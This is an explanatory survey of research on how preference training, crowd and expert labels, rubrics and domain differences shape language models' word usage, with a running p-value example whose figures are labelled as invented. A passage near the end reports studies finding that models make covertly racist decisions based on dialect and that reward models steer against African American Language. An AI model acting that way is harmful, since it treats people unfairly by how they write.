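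Raters may also favour what is familiar, a tendency called *typicality bias*. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes earlier research that says chat models' writing is so alike partly because of this bias. Raters with this bias would favour the definition of the p-value they had met most often, which may be the wrong one outside statistics.

Preference training does not always produce such habits. *Not X, but When* (2026) measured how often a Mandarin construction equivalent to "not X but Y" appeared in the output of 12 open models from different stages of training and of commercial models offered as online services. The commercial models used it 2.4 to 8.7 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.9 in human text. Ten of the open models, including some trained on preferences, used it less than 0.5 times. Its frequency must therefore depend on the developer's particular data and methods.

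### Does post-training make models more human-like?

In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had base models and their post-trained counterparts continue the same openings from five kinds of human text, including news articles and college essays, at about the same length as the originals. They then looked for runs of words that also occurred in a large collection of text from before 2023. In all five kinds, the human continuations had the longest matching runs on average and the post-trained models' had the shortest. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained continuations but 9.2% of the base models'. If Pangram's makers tuned it to chat models, this gap is exaggerated, but the comparison of matching runs doesn't depend on a detector.

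Shapira and colleagues compared how well base and post-trained models predict people's behaviour. They used 120 pairs of models from 23 families and 10,050 decisions people had made in multi-round games. In one game, two players took turns proposing how to divide a sum of money. Each model read the rules and the history so far, and the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to choices such as "accept" and "reject" with what the person did.

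| Setting | Comparisons won by the base model | Comparisons won by the post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models predicted people's decisions better than post-trained models in 213 of the 235 comparisons in games of several rounds, and they still won about five to one when both models received the prompt in the same format. Post-trained models predicted better when people made a single decision, as in one-shot games and lotteries. Within bargaining games, post-trained models won 61 to 32 in the first round, but base models won 82 to 4 from the second round on.

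Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training moves models towards *normative* behaviour (what people approve of or what theory recommends) and away from what people do. Their evidence is that in one-shot games, the post-trained models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. In longer games, people bluff, retaliate and hold grudges, and raters are unlikely to reward answers that do the same. General damage from post-training would not explain why these models did better at the simpler tasks.

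The counts overstate the amount of independent evidence because one model family, Qwen, supplied 97 of the 235 comparisons. The researchers also dropped about half the possible comparisons, either because the models gave too little probability to the permitted choices or because neither model predicted well, but other cut-offs gave the same result. All the people played against language models, sometimes without knowing it.

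*Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like* (Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen, 2024) tested three versions of GPT-3 on verb agreement, the acceptability of sentences and knowledge of everyday events. The version trained with human feedback answered most like people and made similar mistakes.

Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2025) describe the agreement test in *LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning*. The models had to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The dog with the cats", where the nearer noun often misleads people. Across nine kinds of sentence, the original model's scores barely correlated with people's (−0.04), while those of the version trained on feedback correlated strongly (0.86). Accuracy on phrases like the one about the dog fell from 97% to 28% after this training, so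 feedback apparently made the model more human-like by making its grammar worse.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because completing a sentence is a single decision with no history, and post-trained models also predicted people's choices better in that kind of setting. "Human-like" also means something different in each case. A model can share people's difficulty with "The dog with the cats" and still write prose that is easy to tell from a person's.

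Their explanations are harder to reconcile. If post-training moves a model towards what people approve of, its grammar should improve, because few people would defend "The dog with the cats are". Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues suggest that raters may unconsciously have ranked answers with such errors higher, but they have no direct evidence of this. Their detailed comparison also covers only two old models. OpenAI classed the later one as GPT-3.5, so the two may differ in pretraining as well as feedback. Shapira and colleagues have far more models, but none of their games tests word use. Neither study shows whether preference training moves a model's usage towards what people say or towards what they think they should say.

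### Teaching a norm or selecting one

The ideal solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor, so an answer that starts at zero stays at zero. In that sense, preference training can only select among answers the model could already give. But the factor can be so large that the model appears, when tested before and after training, to have learned something new. Suppose the starting model gives an answer once in a million attempts, and raters prefer it to the usual answer four to one. At β = 0.1, its odds rise by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million, and its probability rises to about 51%.

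In practice, raters would probably never see an answer that the model produces so rarely. The developer can add answers from people or other models to the comparisons, which direct preference optimization allows. Preference training can then give the model new material to learn from, as well as a ranking of answers.

According to the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, as quoted in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learned almost entirely during pre-training", while later training teaches the model which formats to use with people. Critics reply that many tasks need a lot of post-training before performance stops improving. The paper argues that terms such as "knowledge" are too vague to settle the dispute, and instead measures how long a program must be added to a model to reach a given performance.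 Post-trained models needed much shorter programs than pretrained ones to reach the same strong performance. On this account, post-training changes a model substantially by making its abilities easier to use, even if they were already there.

Several results are consistent with selection among tendencies the base model already had. In *The One-Word Census*, the share of OLMo 3.1's answers that matched the most common answer among all the models tested rose from 23% to 54% with supervised fine-tuning, but the base version had already ranked the popular answers highly. Even "serendipity", which was missing from 199 of the base version's answers, may have been available from the start, since a word with a 1% chance would be missing from that many answers about one time in seven. The word was rare in the post-training data, so the model did not simply copy it from there. *The Last Fingerprint*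 (2026), a study of em dashes, argues that the tendency to use them comes from the corpus and that post-training determines its strength. It also notes that developers differ in much more than their use of human feedback.

Researchers also disagree about which stage does the selecting. *The One-Word Census* attributes most of the loss of variety to supervised fine-tuning. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and direct preference optimization reduced it. *The One-Word Census* measured the choice of a single word, while the cited study measured whether whole answers meant the same.

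Post-training also appears to change more than which answer a model chooses. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that after post-training, models still represented a text much as before but used that information differently when they answered. In some models, including Gemma 3, less of this information was available at the point where the model answered. A model can therefore retain what it learned about a usage and still become worse at applying it.

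The corpus contains both the correct and the incorrect definition of the p-value, so raters can improve or worsen the model's answer just by choosing between them. The model learns from their choices which definition to give, which it could not learn from how often each appears in the corpus. A developer can estimate in advance how much comparisons will achieve by checking how often the starting model gives the correct definition. If it does so a third of the time, a modest majority of well-informed raters can make that definition the usual answer.

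## Using expert judgment

In the invented p-value example, a crowd with a 55% preference for the misuse raised the model's rate of misuse from 33% to 79%. Statisticians would choose the correct usage more often, but they cost more and there are fewer of them. A developer who hires experts therefore has to decide which items to give them, what to ask, and what to do when they disagree with the crowd or with each other.

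### Choosing the items and the experts

One method is to have several models label everything and give experts the cases on which the models disagree. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tried this on transcripts of tutoring sessions. Two experts had drafted a *codebook*, a set of definitions and rules for labelling what tutors do. Six language models applied the draft to 6,595 utterances, and the researchers scored the disagreement on each utterance as

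D = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ 6

The sum runs over the labels, and p is the share of models that assigned each one. D is 0 when all six models assign the same label, 0.39 when they split three to three between two labels, and 1 when all six assign different labels.

The experts then labelled some of the disputed utterances and gave their reasons, which a language model used to rewrite the codebook. Models that followed the new codebook matched the experts' agreed labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for a codebook that the experts had revised in weekly meetings over six months. The new method took a few hours of expert time, but these experts already knew the task well. Even with the new codebook, the models got more than a third of the labels wrong.

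This method can't find a mistake that all the models share. If six models have learned the same misuse of "p-value", their answers agree, so D is zero and no statistician sees the item. A developer therefore also needs a list of the terms on which ordinary speakers defer to specialists, so that experts can review the items that contain them. A random sample of undisputed items would catch some errors in terms that nobody thought to list.

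Qualifications alone don't show that someone will be a careful rater, so a trial round helps. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, studied hostility towards immigrants in comments on German political parties' TikTok accounts. They hired eight crowdworkers and tested them on 50 comments. They dropped one who failed the attention checks and another who passed them but rarely agreed with the others about which comments were hostile. Both decisions raise measured agreement, but the second is riskier because, on a panel of statisticians, the same rule could remove the only member who had noticed an error.

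### Writing the instructions

A vague question can cause disagreement by itself. In an early pilot, Hakimi and colleagues asked ten people whether each comment was anti-immigrant. Agreement was 0.175 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, apparently because people drew the line between criticism of policy and hostility to a group in different places. The researchers then asked separately whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. Agreement rose to between 0.43 and 0.49 on a similar scale. The new raters had also passed the trial round, which may explain some of the increase.

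A developer could likewise split questions about technical terms in two, asking whether an answer uses the term in its expert sense and whether a newcomer would understand it. A statistician can then call a correct definition clumsy without marking it as wrong.

Experts' own accounts of their criteria can be poor instructions for a model. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model with 8 billion parameters score business proposals as each of nine experts had. One method, model editing, made targeted changes to the model's weights using a few scored examples and a description of the expert. When the description covered only the expert's professional background, the model matched 20% to 39% of the scores, depending on the expert. Adding the expert's stated criteria lowered the match rate for seven of the nine experts, in one case by 13 percentage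 points, and raised it for one.

Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. The experts also described their criteria after scoring the proposals, so they may have given reasons they hadn't used when scoring. A small model may also have made poor use of a longer description, and the study tested only one model and one editing method. For some experts, training on the scores worked much better than editing. For one expert, it raised the match from 9% to 46%, while editing reached only 20%.

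Some criteria were much harder to learn than others. Averaged over the experts and the stages of editing, the model matched 36% of scores for technical validity but 4% for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues explain that a reader can judge the easier criteria from the proposal alone. That doesn't fit market size, where the model matched 34% of scores even though they list it among the criteria that often require outside knowledge.

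Written reasons did help in the tutoring study, where experts explained particular cases on which the models disagreed and had already agreed on much of the codebook. This suggests collecting reasons case by case and testing any general rule against the experts' labels before relying on it.

Raters should also judge each item independently before they discuss it. Otherwise, they may agree only because one of them was persuasive. Even one person's judgments can change. When Lin and colleagues asked experts to score some proposals again after three months, 37.5% of the scores stayed the same and the others moved by one point. Those percentages could come from as few as eight scores, so they are weak evidence of how common such changes are.

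### Measuring agreement

*Inter-rater reliability* is a measure of how consistently different raters judge the same items. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which they agree, but this can look high by chance. Suppose two statisticians check 100 answers for the misuse of "p-value". Each finds it in 10 answers, and they have 5 of these in common, so they agree on 90 answers out of 100. Two people who each picked 10 answers at random would agree on about 82, because

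0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82

*Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the raters achieved:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

If each statistician had found the misuse in 50 answers and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80.

In the German study, a specialist labelled 120 of the comments without seeing the crowd's labels. The specialist marked 36 as anti-immigrant, the crowd majority marked 38, and they agreed on 106 comments, or 88.3%. They would agree on 57.3% by chance, so kappa is 0.73.

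For scores on a scale, researchers often use the *intraclass correlation*, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the answers rather than from the raters or random error. Suppose one rater gives three answers scores of 3, 4 and 5, and another gives them 1, 2 and 3. The raters rank the answers identically, but the version of the measure that compares actual scores is 0.33 because one rater is two points stricter. Under a common guideline, anything below 0.40 is poor. The difference in strictness wouldn't affect the results if the raters only said which answer they preferred.

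### Crowd labels against expert labels

Raters who compare answers can still disagree about which is better. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, measured this disagreement in MultiPref, a collection of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts had judged each comparison, so the data cover two *annotator pools*, the groups from which a developer hires raters. The two experts gave different verdicts 50.1% of the time.

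Each pool had two raters, so a split left no majority. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. Crowdworkers and experts gave different labels on 23.6% of these, counting a tie as a label, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Across the whole collection, they chose opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of comparisons, depending on how one resolves the splits.

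Expertise may not explain most of this difference. Jha made the same comparison on another collection, MT-Bench, between the benchmark's own authors and the experts they had recruited. Neither group was an ordinary crowd, yet they named opposite winners on 8.5% of items, nearly the same rate. The tasks differ, but it seems any two small groups may disagree about this often. The study also does not establish which pool was right.

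Across the whole collection, the pools' labels differed on about half the items, whether the two models being compared were evenly matched or far apart in quality. A developer therefore can't save money by sending experts only the comparisons between similar models.

Despite these differences, crowd and expert labels rank the six models in the same order. A ranking uses each model's average, where disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose the crowd and the experts pick opposite winners in 92 of 1,000 comparisons between two models. If 46 of these disagreements favour each model, both sets of labels give the same win rate. A reward model, however, learns from each comparison, so in those 92 cases crowd labels would train it to prefer the answer the experts rejected. Random disagreements would mostly weaken what it learns, but if they all concerned the meaning of one technical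 term, it would learn the crowd's meaning. Jha expects reward models to inherit such differences but did not train one.

The stable ranking was also partly luck. Changing pools typically moved a model's win rate by about two percentage points, and the two closest models were only 0.8 points apart. Jha estimates a 28% chance that at least one of six models would change places, and an 86% chance for ten models spread over the same range.

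### Models as raters

Many developers use language models as judges because they are cheap, and then report how often the judge agrees with people. That rate depends partly on who those people are. Jha tested three open models as judges, and all three agreed more with the crowd than with the experts. On the measure Jha had chosen in advance, which covers all items, the difference was 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points, and for two of the judges the margin of error included zero difference. The difference was larger, at 3.7 to 6.9 points, on items where the judge gave the same verdict regardless of which answer came first. Jha suggests that the models may have picked up crowd preferences in post-training, but could not check this without information about their data.

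The order of the answers mattered more. When Jha swapped the two answers, the judges reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of items. When only the required reply format changed, one judge gave the same verdict on just 47% of items. Developers should therefore show a judge each pair of answers in both orders and check its verdicts against those of experts in the relevant field.

Model labels can be useful despite such errors. Hakimi and colleagues paid $28 for GPT-5.2 to label almost 26,000 comments, whereas 3,800 human labels cost $316. Small classifiers trained on all the GPT-5.2 labels did better on the human-labelled test than those trained on the human labels, provided GPT-5.2 had answered the same two questions as the people. But another model, Qwen3.5, disagreed with the specialist on 29 of the 120 comments, and in 26 of those it had marked the comment as anti-immigrant when the specialist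 had not. When a model's errors mostly go in the same direction, collecting more of its labels does not cancel them out.

### When experts disagree with each other

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists score 360 answers from four chat models to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes discussing the rubric and practising together, then worked alone. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and the severity of possible harm. Their agreement was poor on every factor, with intraclass correlations from 0.087 to 0.295.

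The researchers stress that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm. Scores for answers that might support suicidal thoughts differed from the three psychiatrists' mean by an average of 0.598 points, compared with 0.461 for answers about ADHD. The average difference was slightly higher, at 0.602, for answers that might reinforce hallucinations. The gap between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale.

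In interviews, the psychiatrists gave different reasons for their scores. Expert A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether the person would seek help, since a safe but cold reply might end the conversation. Expert C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which a model cannot know.

Reliability was lowest for "boundaries", meaning how clearly an answer states the limits of an AI. Expert C gave high scores only to answers that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional, and gave 92% of answers a 2. Expert A was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that A gave a 4.

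A considered those answers adequate, and C thought they lacked a necessary statement, so the average of their scores, 3, matches neither view. A model trained on that average can't learn from it that one added sentence would satisfy C and might not bother A.

Averaging expert ratings can also hide disagreement about definitions. Suppose an answer says that a p-value tells you how surprising the data would be if there were no effect. One statistician gives it a 5 because a schoolchild could follow it, and another gives it a 1 because it omits "at least this extreme". Its average is 3, the same as that of an answer both consider mediocre. A reward model trained on these averages learns to score the two answers equally, even though neither statistician thinks they are equally good.

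Jafari and colleagues conclude that more discussion would not resolve such differences and might only make the experts conform. The interviews support this for boundaries, but the evidence for the other factors is weaker. Three psychiatrists trained in the United States cannot represent the profession, and each scored every answer only once, so some of the variation may come from individual experts being inconsistent. The paper also defines 5 as the best score on every factor, but later treats high harm scores as meaning more harm. Expert C gave the highest harm scores, so under the original definition C saw the least harm, and the paper's description of C as consistently the strictest would be wrong.

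The study also collected no direct comparisons, although it warns that preference training will inherit the problem. Part of the disagreement about boundaries is a difference in strictness. If C had compared pairs of answers, C would presumably have judged most of them ties, which give a reward model little information but don't contradict A.

### Why some panels agree

Other studies found more agreement. The German specialist matched the crowd majority on 96.3% of comments where the crowd was unanimous and 71.8% where it was split. The task was a yes-or-no judgment with a written definition. Using the majority also smoothed out individual quirks, whereas the three psychiatrists' judgments were not pooled. But with only one specialist, the study doesn't show how well specialists would agree among themselves.

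Physicians fall somewhere in between. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 physician judgments of whether an answer to a health question met a particular criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Chance alone would produce much of their agreement, because 77% of all their judgments were that the answer met the criterion. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.38.

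Unlike the psychiatrists, these physicians were about equally strict. Differences between graders explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The physicians tended to agree about clearly good or bad answers and disagree about borderline ones. Missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. A developer can supply missing context, but this would remove only a little of the disagreement because such gaps explained about 3% of it.

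These studies differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. Still, raters agreed more when they applied a definite criterion than when they had to decide how an AI system ought to behave. Explaining the p-value raises both kinds of question. A panel of statisticians should mostly agree on whether a definition confuses two probabilities, because the criterion is definite. Their views on how much precision to give up for a schoolchild depend on what each of them thinks an explanation is for.

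### Combining labels or preserving differences

Developers usually combine labels by majority vote. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement, notes that voting fails when non-experts outnumber experts or when an item has several valid readings. Voting can also magnify a shared error. If each crowdworker has a 55% chance of preferring the misuse, the majority in a group of three will prefer it 57% of the time. Training on the majority votes would raise the rate of misuse to 91%, compared with 79% if the model were trained on the individual choices.

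A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 gives more weight to reliable raters. It first guesses the true label of each item, for example by majority vote, and uses the guesses to estimate how often each rater makes each kind of error. It then uses those error rates to revise the labels, and repeats the two steps until the results stabilize. This works well if each item has one right answer and raters make different mistakes. But if most of the crowd shares a misconception, the method can treat it as correct and give less weight to the statisticians who contradict it. A developer can guard against this by including items whose correct labels the experts have already established.

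Other methods keep the differences between raters. A model can share most of its weights across all raters but have a separate output that predicts each person's labels. That requires many labels from each person, so some researchers instead represent each rater by a list of numbers, which works for thousands of people who have labelled only a few items each. *Jury learning* predicts how individual raters would vote and lets the developer choose whose votes count. A developer could then use the predicted votes of statisticians to judge whether a definition is right and those of schoolteachers to judge whether it is clear. A model can also predict how the raters would split, such as 70% for and 30% against.

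All but the last of these need a record of who gave each label. One preference collection that Jha tried to use contained only combined scores, so nobody can recover how its raters differed. Demographic information is a weak substitute, since Xu and Jurgens report that it does not consistently explain differences on tasks such as judging the similarity of words. Some differences are not worth preserving. In one study Xu and Jurgens cite, people gave inconsistent answers about a quarter of the time across four language tasks.

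Jafari and colleagues recommend measuring reliability separately for each factor and averaging only where it is adequate. They also recommend asking experts to state their approach before they begin, and sending the most disputed cases to a person when the system is in use. A chat model still has to write one answer, but its developer can learn more from a record of the dispute than from an average. If the experts disagree about the right level of detail, for instance, the developer can train the model to ask who the explanation is for.

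### Rubrics written by experts

Experts can also write down what a good answer to a particular question should contain. HealthBench, the source of the physicians' judgments above, is built on such criteria. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, describes it as 5,000 mostly synthetic conversations with 48,562 distinct criteria. A group of 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote the criteria, which cover communication and completeness as well as accuracy. Once the physicians have written a rubric, a language model can apply it to any number of answers. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, HealthBench's standard judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other, which was 55% to 75% of the time.

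Scores have risen quickly. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a developer's report on its own medical model, gives scores of 65.1 for that model and 63.3 for GPT-5.2. A gap that small might depend on who or what applied the criteria.

Developers can train on rubrics too. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, calculated the reward as

r = Σ w c / Σ w

Here c is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not, and w is the criterion's weight. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, with 0.9 for avoiding a common pitfall. A rubric for defining a p-value might look like this:

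| Criterion | Weight | Polished answer with the misuse | Short correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the probability of data at least this extreme if there were no effect | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Avoids calling it the probability that the null hypothesis is true | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Mentions the assumptions of the analysis | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Includes an everyday example | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward | | 0.34 | 0.66 |

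With the same penalty as in the preference example (β = 0.1), this gap would reduce the misuse from 33% to about 2%. A rubric protects a norm of usage only if its author includes that norm. Without the first two criteria, the polished answer would score 1 and the correct one 0.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on various rewards and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench conversations kept out of training. The judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score, which had worked better than adding up the weights.

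| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics by a language model, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics by a language model, from reference answers | 35.9% |

Rubrics clearly worked better than an unguided score, but physicians' rubrics did no better than those a model wrote from reference answers. Expert knowledge may therefore matter more than having experts write each criterion. Rubrics the model wrote without reference answers did barely better than a judge that had only a reference answer. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as concision and correctness, did worse than criteria written for each question. The same model, GPT-4o mini, judged the answers in training and in the final test, so some of the gains may come from learning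 what that judge scores highly.

Rubrics are also useful where automatic tests exist. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in a mathematical solution even when its final answer is right. A program that checks only the answer would accept such a solution.

### Mixing expert and crowd labels for the p-value

Suppose, again with invented figures, that statisticians reject the misuse 90 to 10, while the crowd still favours it 55 to 45. The developer can't afford experts for every comparison, so the reward model trains on a mixture of labels. If 100 of every 1,000 labels come from statisticians, 10 of those and 495 of the crowd's 900 favour the misuse, which gives it a slight majority of 505 to 495. With 200 expert labels, a majority of 540 to 460 rejects the misuse.

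| Share of labels from experts | Labels that favour the misuse | Misuse after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | 79% |
| 5% | 52.75% | 60% |
| 10% | 50.5% | 38% |
| 20% | 46% | 9% |

As before, the model starts with the misuse at 33% and β is 0.1. Every 100 labels from statisticians give a net 80 votes against the misuse, and every 100 from the crowd give a net 10 votes for it, so one expert label offsets eight crowd labels. When one label in nine comes from an expert, the two sides balance and training leaves the misuse at 33%. With a smaller share of expert labels, training increases the misuse, but by less than it would with crowd labels alone.

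In the table, the developer spreads the expert labels evenly over all topics. Suppose there are 10,000 comparisons, 100 of them about p-values, and enough money for 1,000 expert labels. An even spread puts about 10 expert labels on p-values, and the misuse ends near 38%. If the developer instead sends all 100 p-value comparisons to statisticians first, the formula predicts that the misuse will almost vanish, and the developer still has 900 expert labels for other technical terms. Real training would remove less of the misuse, but this approach would probably still work better than spreading the labels evenly.

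## How the task differs by domain

In the running example, a developer should pay statisticians for feedback, because a unit test can't check whether a definition of the p-value is good, most of the web passages misuse the term, and statisticians mostly agree on what it means. Other fields differ on all three points.

| Domain | Can a program check the answer? | How far is common usage from expert usage? | Do experts agree? |
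|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar and dialect | Partly, using sentences that speakers have already judged | Close in edited writing; other dialects have their own rules | On clear cases, but acceptability is a matter of degree |
| Programming | Yes for behaviour and version numbers, partly for style and security | Close for syntax, far apart where a library has changed | On whether code runs, but less on when to upgrade |
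| Medicine | Rarely | Far apart for words such as "negative" and for clinical shorthand | Fairly well when they apply a written guideline, poorly on how an AI should behave |
| Law | Rarely | Far apart for terms of art, though courts often use the ordinary meaning of other words | Often not until a court rules, and then only within its jurisdiction |

### Grammar and dialect

Linguists test a model's grammar with *minimal pairs*, which are two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect. *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "Angela likes Connie" and "Angela like Connie". The model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), a test that covers many languages, reports the share of pairs a model passes and also its certainty on each pair:

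certainty = log P(acceptable) − log P(unacceptable)

If a model assigns "likes" 100 times the probability of "like", its certainty, the natural logarithm of that ratio, is 4.6. If it assigns "likes" a probability only 1% higher, it still passes, but its certainty is 0.01.

The English benchmark BLiMP has 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. A program generated the pairs, and English speakers validated them. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) used BLiMP to study seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, and found that different types of agreement relied on the same units inside the models. This suggests that models learn agreement partly as a general pattern, not only as a list of familiar phrases.

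Models match the intended label more often than people do on some English constructions, according to research cited in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026). But the intended label can be wrong, because programs that generate pairs sometimes produce a contrast that native speakers don't make. Speakers also disagree with one another. The 2026 study used 348 BLiMP pairs, each rated by about 20 crowdworkers, and 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, each judged by 12 native speakers. Both sets include every individual judgment.

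It examines what happens when language models do this checking instead, and its title states the result. In an invented example, a model passes 850 of 1,000 pairs. A similar model, acting as the validator, then discards 150 pairs, including 100 that the first model failed. The first model now passes 800 of the remaining 850, so its score rises from 85% to 94% although its grammar is the same. Some of the discarded pairs may have been faulty, but only speakers can tell which.

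Researchers also disagree about how to test chat models. Some compare the probabilities a model assigns to sentences, as above, while others ask the model which sentence is grammatical. These methods measure different parts of what the model has learned about correct usage, since a model may recognise a mistake when asked and still make it when writing.

"Angela like Connie" is a mistake only in some varieties of English. Speakers of African American Language, for example, can leave the -s off such a verb. A model that prefers "likes" after a page of text in that variety would pass the test but wrongly predict what the writer would say next. The share of pairs passed therefore measures conformity to one variety. A developer who wants the model to understand other varieties needs pairs judged by people who speak them.

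A model may also treat people differently because of how they write. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that AI makes covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) compares the effect of implicit signals such as dialect with that of an explicit user profile. The distinction matters because removing every mention of race from a prompt doesn't remove the dialect.

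Post-training can add to the problem. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) tested reward models and found that they steer strongly towards White Mainstream English and against African American Language. As with the misuse of "p-value", training could turn even a slight preference into the model's usual choice.

It isn't obvious that the developer should reverse this. Some speakers may want answers in their own variety, and others may find it patronising for a chatbot to imitate them. *Rejected Dialects* notes that perceptions vary within the community and recommends letting its speakers decide. Understanding a dialect is a separate requirement, and a model can meet it without writing in the dialect.

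### Programming

A test of code checks only what its author thought to test, so programming may not be the easiest of the four domains, even though a computer can run the code. For example, a function that pastes a user's name straight into a database command works for ordinary names but also lets an attacker enter their own command. Tests can also pass when code breaks the team's conventions or calls a *deprecated* function, one that the library's maintainers have told programmers to stop using. Such functions usually keep working for some time before the maintainers remove them.

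The corpus favours these functions because old code stays online. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites a finding that programmers eventually replace only 22% of deprecated uses. Take a function with 1,000 uses on the day its maintainers deprecate it. At that rate, 780 uses remain and 220 change to the replacement. Suppose programmers then write 400 new calls, all of them correct. The deprecated function still accounts for 780 of 1,400 uses, or 56%, and a model that always picks the most probable option will call it every time. The replacement needs more than 560 new calls to gain a majority. (All these numbers except the 22% are invented.)

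The library maintainers' rule is clear, and many of the programmers who wrote the old calls followed the rule in force at the time. Those calls became wrong when the library changed. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024) found that every model it tested had trouble with deprecated calls, and that the surrounding code affected the results, as source inference would predict. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of those models, GPT-3.5, used deprecated functions in 37.4% of its calls.

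Code also has more than one right answer. Liu and colleagues show five completions of a program that checks whether an object is close enough to its goal. One used the deprecated function torch.norm, and another used its official replacement, torch.linalg.norm. The other three measured closeness differently, for instance by comparing each coordinate separately. A checker that accepted only the official replacement would have marked those three as errors.

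Sometimes the old usage is the right one, because a company may run an old version of a library for years and its code has to follow that version's rules. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) presents 328 Python problems that each specify a library version, with tests that run the answer under that version. In one, the model had to draw a violin plot, a type of chart, with version 0.13.0 of the library Seaborn. GPT-4o mini set the smoothing with the parameter "bw", which that version had deprecated in favour of "bw_method" and "bw_adjust".

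The best models of early 2025 solved about half of the problems. Most of the versions were old enough to be in the models' training data, so the difficulty was mainly choosing the right usage for the version named. When Misra and colleagues gave the models the error messages from failed tests and let them try again, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 48.8% to 65.9%, and GPT-4.1 mini's from 44.2% to 68.0%. These scores come from a separate set of hidden tests, so the models had not simply fitted their code to the test they saw.

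Documentation also helps, but only partly. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 older models descriptions of 270 library changes made after the models were trained. With only a short description of the change, about 75% of the models' programs adopted it at least partly, and 42.55% of those programs ran. With the full documentation, 66.36% ran. Telling the models to reason first or to check their own work raised the share that ran by about 11 points. Many of the failures came from wrong parameters and invented behaviour, so a model can follow the new rule in outline and still get its details wrong.

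Current coding agents, which can run commands and look things up, have a similar problem with version numbers. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) gave two agents 60 tasks that needed an outside package, without naming it, and ran each task three times. It counted a version as stale if the project would not install the latest release.

| Where the package comes from | Claude Opus 5.5, stale runs | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, stale runs |
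|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

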